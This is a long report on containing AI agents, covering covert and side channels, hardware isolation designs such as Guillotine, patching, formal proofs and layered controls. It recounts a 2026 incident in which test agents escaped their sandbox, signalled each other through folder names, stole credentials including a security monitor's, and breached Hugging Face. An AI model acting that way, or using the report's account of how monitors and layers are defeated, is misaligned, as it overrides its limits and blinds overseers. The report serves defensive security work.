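A covert channel is often slow, but even a slow channel can leak a short secret. At one bit per second, a 256-bit cryptographic key would leak in a little over four minutes, and at one bit per minute, in about four and a quarter hours. A gigabyte of customer records would take about 250 years at one bit per second. Limiting a channel's speed can therefore protect a large database but not a key.

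The simplest rule is that a confined program must never call another program. Lampson rejected this as "quite impractical", because even a request to the operating system can leak information. The replacement rule is that any program it calls must be either trustworthy or confined too. OpenAI's package service broke this rule in July because it was neither trustworthy nor confined.

To block covert channels, the supervisor might also have to slow a program down or generate pointless disk activity to hide what the program is doing. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who thought that a system could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead but that closing covert channels would make it unreasonably slow. Better code doesn't remove the problem either, because covert channels usually arise as a side effect of trusted software that is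 working properly, according to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*.

For most agent owners, covert channels are a lesser concern than flaws and approved connections. A covert channel carries information only if the receiver knows how to read it, and it doesn't by itself give the agent control of anything. The risk is greater when several copies of a model share a host. OpenAI's agents improvised a message board out of folder names, so an owner can't assume that copies in separate virtual machines won't find a way to signal each other.

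In a *side channel*, unlike a covert channel, a program leaks information unintentionally. A processor keeps recently used data in fast memory called a cache, and a virtual machine may share that cache with its hypervisor. By measuring how long its own operations take, code in the virtual machine can sometimes work out what the hypervisor has been doing, or even recover a key. The agent in the Trail of Bits test tried to read the host's memory through flaws in the processor. Although the researcher had switched off the kernel's protections against such flaws, the method proved too unreliable, and the agent found it easier to exploit ordinary software.

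### Confidential computing

Some processors can encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that the host's operating system and hypervisor can't read it, and can prove to an outsider which software the virtual machine is running. This is called *confidential computing*, and its usual customers are companies that don't fully trust whoever runs the host. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of how the technique applies to agents, therefore focuses on attackers who control the infrastructure.

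Containing an agent is the opposite problem, because the agent is inside the virtual machine and the host needs protection. Encrypting the agent's memory does not stop it from attacking the hypervisor, and makes the agent harder for its owner to inspect. Encrypting other programs' memory can still limit what an agent gains by escaping. If the company's payroll program ran in a confidential virtual machine, an agent that took over the server could shut the program down but could not read its memory.

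*Airlock* (2026) proposes using the same hardware to protect the controls. The agent runs in one confidential virtual machine, and the software that checks and records its actions runs in another. The design aims to keep the checks and records intact even if the agent takes over both its sandbox and the host's operating system. This protection would have been useful at OpenAI, where agents obtained secrets belonging to a security monitoring tool. It depends on how well the processor separates the two virtual machines, and side channels may weaken that separation.

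### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes designing the processor and the hypervisor together, on the assumption that the AI model is hostile. An ordinary processor runs a virtual machine and its hypervisor on the same cores (the units that carry out instructions) and separates them by privilege level. Guillotine would give the model and the hypervisor separate cores and separate memory. No wiring would connect the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory, so the model could not read that memory or find traces of the hypervisor's work in a shared cache.

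Control would run only from the hypervisor to the model. A hypervisor core could pause a model core, read and change its memory, or cut its power. It could also stop the model from creating new executable code at runtime.

To use the network, a disk or a graphics processor, the model would write a request in a small area of shared memory and alert a processor core that runs the hypervisor. The hypervisor would examine the request, communicate with the device and write back the result. Each connection to a device, called a port, is an object capability that the hypervisor grants to the model. The hypervisor would not have to simulate devices or share a processor between virtual machines, so it could be much simpler than usual. Mickens and colleagues want a mathematical proof that its code is correct.

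Guillotine would have six levels of isolation. At the first, the model could use its ports normally. The system would restrict the ports at the second level and close them all at the third. At the fourth, it would switch off the power and disconnect the cables. At the fifth, it would damage the cables so that someone had to replace them, and at the sixth, it would destroy the equipment. Three of seven administrators could tighten the isolation, but loosening it would take five. If the hypervisor lost contact with the administrators' console, the system would disconnect itself.

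The paper presents a design but no working machine. Building one would require new processors, and sending every request through the hypervisor would probably slow down a model that makes many requests. The design also relies on a detector to recognise when the model is misbehaving, but does not specify how the detector would work.

Guillotine is strongest against an agent that attacks the machine it runs on, and would protect less against the route that OpenAI's agents took. If the model had a port to the package service, the hypervisor would have to distinguish attacks on that service from ordinary requests. Mickens and colleagues accept that the hypervisor must determine which requests are reasonable, and better hardware does not make this easier.

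### When the agent needs packages, data and people

The main objection to isolation is that an agent needs outside connections to do useful work. A coding agent needs packages, a data analysis agent needs data, and both must deliver results. Each connection creates a possible route around the isolation, and strengthening the isolation elsewhere does not close it.

Some illustrative numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the boundary between an agent and its host has a 10% chance of containing a usable flaw. The agent may also contact ten services, each with a 3% chance. The chance of at least one route is

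q = 1 − 0.9 × 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 34%

Moving the agent to a dedicated computer removes the 10% but leaves *q* at 26%. If the owner keeps the old boundary and cuts the number of services from ten to two, *q* falls to 15%. Making both changes lowers it to 6%. An owner who has already put the agent in a virtual machine may therefore gain more by removing services than by buying separate computers.

Developers can also limit what the remaining services provide. After the July intrusion, OpenAI barred its high-risk work from any internet access, including access through another service. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, this work may use only a service that supplies stored copies of internet material, and only where a particular task needs it. This follows Lampson's rule that a confined program may call only programs that are trustworthy or confined themselves. Stored copies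 work well for packages, since most projects need the same ones every day, but less well for questions about current news.

An owner can also limit when a connection is open. Vercel lets a sandbox start with full internet access to install packages, then lose it before any untrusted code runs. The connection can reopen to deliver results after a user approves. Limiting access this way protects against the agent only if the agent isn't running while the connection is open. It doesn't protect against a malicious package, except that the package can't send anything out while the connection is closed.

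Credentials can stay outside the sandbox. Cloudflare (2026) describes a design in which a program between the sandbox and the internet adds the password or key to each approved request as it leaves. The agent never has the credential, so it can't post the credential on a message board for other agents or leave it where a later run will find it. But while the agent is running, it can still make any request that the credential allows, which could include deleting a database.

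Anthropic fixed the problem with uploads from Cowork with a new filter that lets a request through to Anthropic's service only if it carries the key issued for that session. The general approach is to approve particular functions and accounts, where an ordinary allowlist would approve a whole website.

All these designs add new software at the boundary, which may have flaws. Anthropic found that the widely used hypervisor and container filters in its products were dependable, but the filter it built itself failed. This is a reason to use a few simple, well-tested filters rather than a different one for each service. The rules also take work to maintain. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* observes that a fixed set of rules tends to be too strict for some tasks and too loose for others, and reports research on sandboxes that adjust as the agent works. Such a sandbox would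 need to assess the agent's behaviour correctly, and a deceptive agent might cause it to loosen the rules.

The objection shows that isolation can't make a useful agent perfectly safe. But an agent that can get stored packages from one small service can do much of the same work as one that can contact a large service with its own internet access, and it has far fewer routes out of its isolation.

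### Work that an agent can do offline

Full disconnection suits tasks whose inputs the owner can list in advance. The company's coding agent could fix a failing test offline if somebody first copied in the source code, the packages and a model to run. An agent could also analyse private records or search a program for flaws offline. Vercel recommends blocking all outgoing traffic for untrusted code and for agents that work on private data. Many hacking tests, such as those in ExploitGym, could also run offline because the agent gets its materials at the start.

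An agent can't answer customers, manage a live website, look up current prices or do research on the web without an internet connection. The agent that breached the Medicare portal was doing web research. For these tasks, an owner can restrict the connection but not remove it.

An owner who chooses disconnection should check that it is real, because a setup error can undo it, as OpenAI reports of Irregular's tests.

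An agent on a disconnected computer can still cause harm through the results people take off it. A coding agent, for example, could write a harmful program that does its damage after someone installs it elsewhere. A reviewer may miss a well-hidden flaw in a thousand lines of code, so the protection from disconnecting the computer is limited by how well the company reviews the results. Results with a fixed, simple form are much safer. If an agent examines private medical records and is limited to answering yes or no on whether a treatment worked, its report can leak at most one bit of information.

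## Reducing exploitable flaws by patching and formal verification

Even a well-isolated agent can send requests to some software, such as a hypervisor or a package server. If that software has no usable flaw, skill at finding flaws won't help the agent there. Patching and formal verification are therefore a reply to the first premise of the argument about permissions, that most access controls contain flaws. This approach is attractive because a repaired flaw is useless to every agent, including more skilled ones not yet built.

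Owners mostly rely on patching, in which the software's developers fix flaws after someone finds them. Patching makes software safer but never shows that no flaws are left. A mathematical proof can show that a program has no flaws of a particular kind, but until recently proofs took so much expert work that few programs had one.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, a large effort to use AI to find software flaws before attackers do. Selected organisations use the AI model Mythos Preview to search their own software, and Anthropic uses it to search open-source software that many others depend on. According to IT Brew's *Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings*, the project started with 50 partners and added about 150 more in June. In October, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that members would move into a broader programme for security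 professionals.

An open-source flaw stays dangerous until several groups of people have done their part. Outside security firms check that it is real. The program's maintainers, who are often volunteers, write a fix and release it. Then everyone who runs the program has to install the new version. Anthropic (2026) publishes totals for most of these stages:

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
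|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Patch installed by users | Unknown |

Some findings skip a stage. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside check.

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reports and 97 patches as of 22 May. By November, the share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched had roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

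VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, counting only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September, and comparing them with all 37,966 candidates. That comparison is unfair, since maintainers can't fix flaws nobody has reported to them. But even by Anthropic's higher count of 629 fixes, about seven in eight reported flaws remain unpatched.

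Checking the findings takes a lot of human time. Outside firms confirmed 94% of those they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. The maintainers of curl rejected a larger share of reports that nobody had checked first. Of the 34 that VulnCheck describes, they rejected 19, rated six as low severity, and had yet to assess nine.

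Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed the backlog on its limited capacity to validate findings. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan and review the results themselves. This gets reports out faster but gives more work to maintainers who were already behind. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

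Organisations seem to repair flaws faster when they search their own code and can assign staff to fix what they find. HotHardware reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A company with enough engineers may therefore do much better on its own programs than the open-source totals suggest.

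### Installing the fix

A patch protects a computer only after someone installs it. Until then, its release can raise the risk, because anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. In July, OpenAI's agents took over the company's research cluster by adapting a public exploit for a flaw that the company had not yet patched.

Suppose developers disclose 12 serious flaws a year in the software around an agent, and the company running it takes two weeks to install each fix. If those periods don't overlap, the software has a known, unpatched flaw for 168 days, or 46% of the year. Installing each fix within two days cuts this to 24 days, or about 7%. Suppliers can help by releasing fixes sooner. The Next Web reports that Oracle has moved from quarterly to monthly patches.

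The software that confines agents needs these patches too. Anthropic lists flaws that its models found in the Linux kernel, in runc (a program that starts containers), and in Firecracker, which the agent in the Trail of Bits test failed to break. The Firecracker flaw could have let code in a virtual machine corrupt memory on the host.

### Flaws that a search misses

Patching has to be nearly complete to keep an agent out, because one remaining flaw can be enough to let it through. Suppose a boundary has ten flaws that an agent could use, and the owner has an independent 90% chance of finding and fixing each one. The chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With a 99% chance of fixing each flaw, the chance that at least one remains is still about 10%.

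An agent might also miss a flaw that the owner's search missed, especially if it runs on the same model the owner used. A newer model is more likely to find it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers tests on logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule that its developers intended but may never have written down. Automatic tools tend to miss these bugs because they often don't cause a crash. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that, given only the source code, Claude Opus 4.5 found five of 21 old bugs and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. An owner who had searched with Opus 4.5 would have left at least ten bugs that Mythos 5.2 could find.

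The later models did better partly because they recalled many of the older bugs from training. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. The sample is small, but it supports repeating the search whenever a better model comes out.

An owner who can use only public models also searches for flaws with weaker tools than some agents have. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* reports that an unreleased Anthropic model found flaws in Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux, and built working exploits for all five. These products are among the most carefully maintained in the world. Fixes are now available, but many earlier searches had missed the flaws.

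### Software that hardly anyone maintains

A company's less popular programs may be in worse condition. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains that human attackers used to concentrate on popular software because building an exploit costs about the same whether a program has ten users or a million. An exploit that costs $50,000 to build and earns $100 per victim needs 500 victims to break even, but only five if AI cuts the cost to $500.

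The same lack of attention delays repairs. Zhuo and colleagues point to embedded systems and niche web services that depend on barely maintained components. These components may have nobody to read a flaw report, let alone write a fix. Anthropic has concentrated its searches elsewhere, on open-source projects that support much of the internet. It had scanned more than 1,000 of them by May. Even when a fix exists, it can be hard to install. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told IT Brew that providers of critical infrastructure find patching especially difficult.

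The paper argues from economics and does not measure how long patches take. The attackers it describes are criminals who choose the most profitable of many targets. An agent trying to get around a refusal has fewer targets to choose from and will try whatever it can reach, which might be a deployment tool that one employee wrote for 20 colleagues. Having few users doesn't protect that tool from the agent, so the owner should search it for flaws or disconnect it from the agent.

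Developers can also disable code that most users don't need, so that attackers can't reach its flaws, even those nobody has found yet. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic used Claude to look for such code in 25 open-source projects. In OpenSSH, a program for remote access, people who had not logged in could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code for a feature that was off by default. The developers blocked this access in their next version. Claude also found combinations of settings that silently disabled security checks, including one combination that had gone unnoticed for 21 years.

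### What a proof of a kernel establishes

A proof can cover every case, not just those that someone tests. The standard example is seL4, a very small kernel that controls access through object capabilities. Its developers, at the Australian research centre NICTA, completed the main proof in 2009.

They wrote a specification, which is a precise mathematical description of what each kernel operation should do, and proved that the kernel's C code never does anything else:

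behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours that the specification allows

The proof shows that certain conditions hold when the kernel starts, for example that no two objects overlap in memory. It then shows that every operation preserves these conditions, so they hold after any sequence of requests, however long or hostile. A program called a proof checker verified each logical step.

A later proof showed that the specification itself enforces access control, so a program can't change data unless its object capabilities allow it. Together, the two proofs rule out using a flaw in the proved code to make unauthorized changes.

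The proofs assume that the processor and memory behave as the mathematical model describes. Some devices, such as network cards, can write directly to memory, so the owner must restrict them or trust that they won't overwrite the kernel. The original proof also assumed that the compiler, the start-up code and some low-level assembly code were correct, although researchers later extended it to the compiled code on some processors. The proofs cover only certain processors and kernel settings. The owner must also assign the right permissions, because if the agent starts with an object capability for the payroll file, seL4 will correctly grant it access.

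According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying the seL4 microkernel's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. Linux, the kernel most agents run on, has tens of millions of lines, so the same approach was never practical for it.

Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* recounts how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited experts to break into a helicopter's formally verified flight control software, and they failed. The formal proof is stronger evidence of security than the failed attack because, as Anderson said of tiger teams, the next team might be better.

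### Proofs written by AI

AI could greatly reduce the effort of writing proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs suits language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again, so mistakes do little harm. People then have to trust the checker, which is small, but not the model. Checkers can have bugs too. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the proof language Lean has several versions of its core checker, written in different programming languages, so that one version can catch another's errors.

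Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the largest application of this kind of verification to security so far. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification, to have Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use).

The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. There are about 10²⁴¹ possible inputs of just 100 bytes, so a fuzz test can try almost none of them. Claude turned existing tests into specifications that cover every input up to a size limit, then wrote proofs for 239 of the tests' entry points. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that any input under 64 MB leads to a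 normal exit, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

Smith (2026) notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs apply to compiled code, so a compiler error can't invalidate them. A typical proof runs to about 600,000 lines, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, and a separate checker, Rocq, verified every proof. The work also exposed bugs that years of testing had missed, including one in an image decoder that took an input of about 64 MB to trigger. Where Claude found a bug, it could fix the code and prove the new version, but that guarantee doesn't cover owners who still run the old version.

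The guarantees are narrower than "123 secure libraries" suggests. They cover programs that do one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor in a simplified model of Linux, whereas most servers use other processors and do many things at once. They also cover a library only as the tests use it, so a program that calls other functions, or calls the same ones differently, may still trigger a flaw.

A program can also have a serious flaw without ever crashing. Anthropic lists one in Rocket.Chat, a messaging program, that let an attacker skip the login and get an administrator's permissions. A proof that the program always exits normally would not rule out such a flaw. To rule it out, someone would have to specify who may get those permissions and prove that the program gives them to nobody else.

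### What a proof leaves open

A program can be proved to meet its specification even if the specification is wrong. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz notes that somebody must first define how a program should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything. Tymshare's operating system followed its rules when it let the compiler overwrite the billing file, because the compiler had permission to write there. Proving that the system followed those rules would not have protected the file.

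The software that runs may also differ from the version that was proved correct. Anthropic and its partners built FlashProve, a prototype that proves which AI model wrote a reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the developers proved its protocol secure but don't promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all match. A proved program may also depend on unproved software. kirancodes's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a proved version of the compression program zlib and finding a memory flaw in the unproved Lean runtime it runs on.

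Hardware can break a proof's assumptions too. A faulty memory chip might change a stored permission, and a side channel might leak a key through timing that the proof's model leaves out. The computer might also start the wrong software. Help Net Security reports that Claude found a flaw in the firmware of Caliptra, a component that checks a chip's software. The flaw could have allowed unverified firmware to run, and the developers have since fixed it.

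A formally verified kernel also does not remove flaws in the services an agent can contact. If OpenAI's package service had run on seL4, the kernel would still have allowed its requests to the internet, because the service had permission to make them. In the earlier example of an agent that could contact ten services, most of the risk would remain even if the boundary were perfect.

Patching and proof therefore address the four kinds of failure from July very unevenly:

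| Kind of failure | Does patching remove it? | Does proof remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaw | Only if someone finds and fixes it before an agent uses it | Yes, if the specification rules it out and the assumptions hold |
| Known but unpatched flaw | Yes, once the owner installs the fix | Yes, on the same conditions, once the owner installs the proved version |
| Exposed or shared credential | No | No |
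| Permitted function used in an unintended way | No, unless the developers change the function | Only if the specification forbids that use |

Formal verification could have helped most with the unknown flaws, which the agents needed to escape OpenAI's test environment. But Artifactory is far larger than seL4, and proving that it never crashed would not have been enough. Someone would also have had to prove that it contacted only approved destinations and accepted only genuine logins. Such proofs would be much easier for a small service that only hands out stored packages.

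Even if Artifactory had been fully formally verified, it would have accepted the stolen signing key, because it could not have identified who was using the key.

The message board is a less clear case. An owner could specify that nothing one agent does may affect what another agent sees, and a service that let agents leave notes for each other could not then be proved to meet the specification. Artifactory would need a redesign to meet it, because it stores what users upload and shows it to others. A read-only copy of the packages could come much closer, because agents cannot add anything to it.

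## Layering controls so that one failure is not enough

Patching and proof leave some unknown flaws in place, and neither stops an agent from using a leaked password. An owner can still layer several controls so that an agent that gets past one meets another. Security engineers call this *defence in depth*. It works only if the controls don't all fail together.

Layered controls serve three purposes. Prevention blocks an action, as a firewall does. Detection alerts someone to a breach or an attempted breach. Response stops the agent and takes away whatever it has gained. Suppose a company runs its coding agent in a virtual machine behind a firewall, with a monitor on the agent's traffic and an engineer on call who can shut the agent down. If the agent takes over the virtual machine, it must still get through the firewall. If it does, the monitor may alert the engineer before the agent reaches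 anything important.

After the July intrusion, OpenAI concluded that every security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls across prevention, detection and mitigation. How well these layers protect a system depends mostly on whether they really are independent of one another.

### The arithmetic of four layers

Suppose each of four layers fails in 5% of attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail in the same attempt is

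0.05⁴ = 0.00000625, or 0.000625%

Over 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 0.6%. With only one layer, a breach would be almost certain.

Now suppose that 10% of each layer's failures come from something that defeats all four at once, such as a stolen password that all four accept. This is a *common-cause failure*. The usual way to estimate its effect is the beta-factor model. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides on risk assessment, defines the beta-factor, β, as the fraction of an item's failures that have a shared cause. If *Q* is the chance that one layer fails and *m* is the number of layers, then approximately

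chance that all layers fail = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ᵐ

The term βQ is the chance that a shared cause makes all the layers fail together, and the other term is the chance that they all fail separately in the same attempt. In the example, the sum is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.045⁴, or about 0.5%. That is 800 times the figure for independent layers, and the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 attempts is about 99%.

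This table gives the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 attempts, with each layer still failing 5% of the time:

| Number of layers | Independent | β = 1% | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 12% | 46% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 40% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 39% | 99.3% |

Adding another layer hardly helps if the layers share a cause of failure. An owner with four layers and a β of 10% would gain far more by finding and removing that shared cause than by adding a fifth layer.

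Rausand reports that a checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems, gives a β between 0.5% and 10%, depending on the equipment. These values are probably too low for controls on an agent. Industrial sensors fail through wear, bad installation or a harsh environment, whereas a hacking agent may be looking for a weakness that several controls share. The model is also crude, because it allows a shared cause to defeat all the layers but never just two or three of them.

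### What layers can have in common

Rausand recommends finding shared causes by looking for similarities, such as the same software, staff, procedures or location. For controls on an agent, the most important similarities are shared code, credentials, administrators and information.

Layers that run the same code share its flaws. If the company's firewall and the host of its virtual machine both run Linux, one kernel flaw might defeat both. If they accept the same administrator password, an agent that finds it can get past both without exploiting a flaw.

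Two controls from different suppliers can still fail together if one person configures both. An administrator who wrongly believes that the package server has no internet access will probably configure both to let the agent contact it. If someone else configures the second control, the company has a chance to notice the mistake.

Layers can also depend on the same information. A monitor that reads records written by the agent's machine becomes unreliable once the agent controls that machine. Records made by separate network equipment would still be accurate, unless the agent had taken over that equipment too.

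One layer's failure can also give the agent what it needs to defeat another. Rausand distinguishes these *cascading failures* from common-cause failures, but they are just as dangerous. The secrets that agents read inside OpenAI on 19 July included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, so a failure of prevention also threatened detection. A company can remove that connection by keeping its monitoring credentials in a different store, under a different administrator.

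### Programs written independently

Two controls may not fail independently, even if different people built them. The classic test of this assumption, Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, examined a method in which several teams write the same program and the computer accepts the majority's answer.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a carefully tested reference program.

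Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed. Given their individual failure rates, we would expect only about 126 such tests if the failures had been independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

Separating the programmers did not prevent them from making the same mistakes. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and all the shared faults that the researchers had analysed appeared in programs from both universities. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places.

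The programs had at most about 1,000 lines and all solved the same problem, so the tenfold excess may not apply to other software. Supporters of the method criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had described it inaccurately. Multiple versions may still be useful, but the experiment shows that developing them separately is not enough to justify multiplying their failure rates together.

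The tests were random, so a shared fault mattered only when a test happened to trigger it. But an agent that finds an input that defeats two controls can use it every time.

The idea may become popular again. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write and that people are experimenting with many versions of the same program. A company could have a model write two different filters for its agent. But filters written by the same model might well share more faults than the students' programs did, because the students were more diverse authors.

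Testing can't easily settle whether layers are independent either. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence for software that must almost never fail. In the four-layer example, the company would need about 480,000 attempts without a breach to be 95% confident that the joint failure rate is no higher than 0.000625%.

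### Choosing layers that fail on different attacks

If each of two layers is strong where the other is weak, they fail together less often than independent layers would. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies this idea to intrusion detectors, programs that look for signs of an attack.

For any attack *x*, let θ_A(x) be the chance that detector A misses it and θ_B(x) the chance that detector B does. Let Q_A and Q_B be the averages of these over all the attacks that the owner expects. Even if the two detectors work separately on each attack, the chance that both miss the next one is

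Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, cov, is positive if the detectors tend to miss the same attacks, negative if each tends to catch what the other misses, and zero if their weaknesses are unrelated.

Suppose half of all attacks use a software flaw and half use a stolen credential. The company already has a detector that misses 1% of the attacks that use flaws and 19% of those that use credentials, or 10% on average. It can choose among three others that also miss 10% on average:

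| Second detector misses | Both miss, with an even mix of attacks | Both miss, if the agent uses only credentials |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of flaws, 19% of credentials | 1.81% | 3.61% |
| 10% of each | 1% | 1.9% |
| 19% of flaws, 1% of credentials | 0.19% | 0.19% |

Adding the detector with the opposite strengths works almost ten times better than adding the one with the same strengths, although all three detectors look equally good on their own. It also protects against an agent that learns which attacks work best, because the pair is no weaker against one kind of attack than another.

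Littlewood and Strigini call this *tailored diversity*. They contrast it with *separation*, which only keeps layers from sharing causes of failure, and *forced diversity*, which makes the layers different without matching them to particular threats. To tailor layers, an owner needs failure rates for each kind of attack, but most published tests of detectors gave only an average. Each extra detector also produces more false alarms, which take up staff time.

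Some layers add no protection against a particular attack. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find one another. If an attacker has to guess a different password for each server, attacking all 13 takes 13 times the effort of attacking one. If they all have the same hidden flaw, attacking all 13 takes hardly more effort than attacking one. If corrupting one server is enough to corrupt the whole system, the attacker has 13 chances to succeed. A monitoring tool with powerful access to every machine could create the same problem, because an agent that took it over would control everything it monitors.

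### Defeating the layers one at a time

OpenAI argues that when controls are independent, a group of agents must get around all of them at once. The 0.6% figure depends on the same assumption. But an agent that gets past one layer may be able to keep what it gained while it works on the next, as agents did in July with their stolen logins and shared notes. At AISI, one agent left accounts and files that later agents found and used.

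Suppose an agent tries one layer at a time, each try has a 5% chance of success, and the agent never loses its progress. It will need about 80 tries on average to get through all four layers, even though the layers are perfectly independent. What prevents this is a response that removes the agent's gains and makes it start again. The table shows how the speed of that response affects the chance that the agent gets through within 1,000 tries:

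| When the owner removes everything the agent has gained | Chance that it passes all four layers |
|---|---|
| After every 5 tries | 0.6% |
| After every 10 tries | 10% |
| After every 20 tries | 55% |
| Never | Almost 100% |

Preventive layers therefore mostly allow more time for detection and response, so four layers offer little more protection than one if nobody acts on the first breach.

### The alerts at OpenAI

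OpenAI had time to act in July, and its monitoring worked more than once. This is how the company detected and responded to its agents' activity:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use the message board, and agents reach the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents probing the research network | On-call staff investigated and advised that the test could continue |
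| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package service | Responders took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | No new alert | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service | Responders began to stop the tests five and a half hours later |

The 27 June alert came two weeks before agents first obtained private files from Hugging Face. Responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. Detection had worked, but nobody stopped the agents, who had become administrators of the service the day before the alert and kept that access for another eight days.

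OpenAI had relaxed its usual safeguards because this was a hacking test. The staff who read the alert may have found the activity less alarming for the same reason, since they would expect to see hacking. If so, the prevention and detection layers shared a weakness. A rule that any activity outside the sandbox stops the test would not have depended on the staff's judgement.

The response on 5 July was much stronger. Responders discovered the agents' administrator access, and OpenAI reported the flaw behind it to the service's maker. But the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand how important the message board was. The tests resumed two days later, and agents were back on the internet within a day.

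Rebuilding the service removed the agents' accounts but not everything they had gained. The internal research model had trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet through the service. OpenAI found that similar unauthorised behaviour had earned rewards in training, which made the model more likely to repeat it. Repairing only the computers may therefore leave a new run with some of the previous run's advantages.

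OpenAI describes no alert from its own systems between 8 and 13 July, when the agents were attacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face's security team, the most independent layer of control, detected the intrusion separately, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. Agents read the 956 stored secrets at 14:43 and gained full control of a host machine at 15:59. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Over the following hours, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

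Shutting down the model itself took longer. OpenAI believed by 23 July that it had stopped all work with that family of models, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version. Axios describes several of the earlier signs as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

### Whether the present monitoring would have worked

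OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which it also checks for signs of deception, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards. It says the current system would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI made this claim after it had learned what the agents did and had used that knowledge to improve its searches for such behaviour. The next group of agents may do something that the monitor has no instructions to look for. A fair test would use incidents that the monitor's designers hadn't seen, and would also count false alarms.

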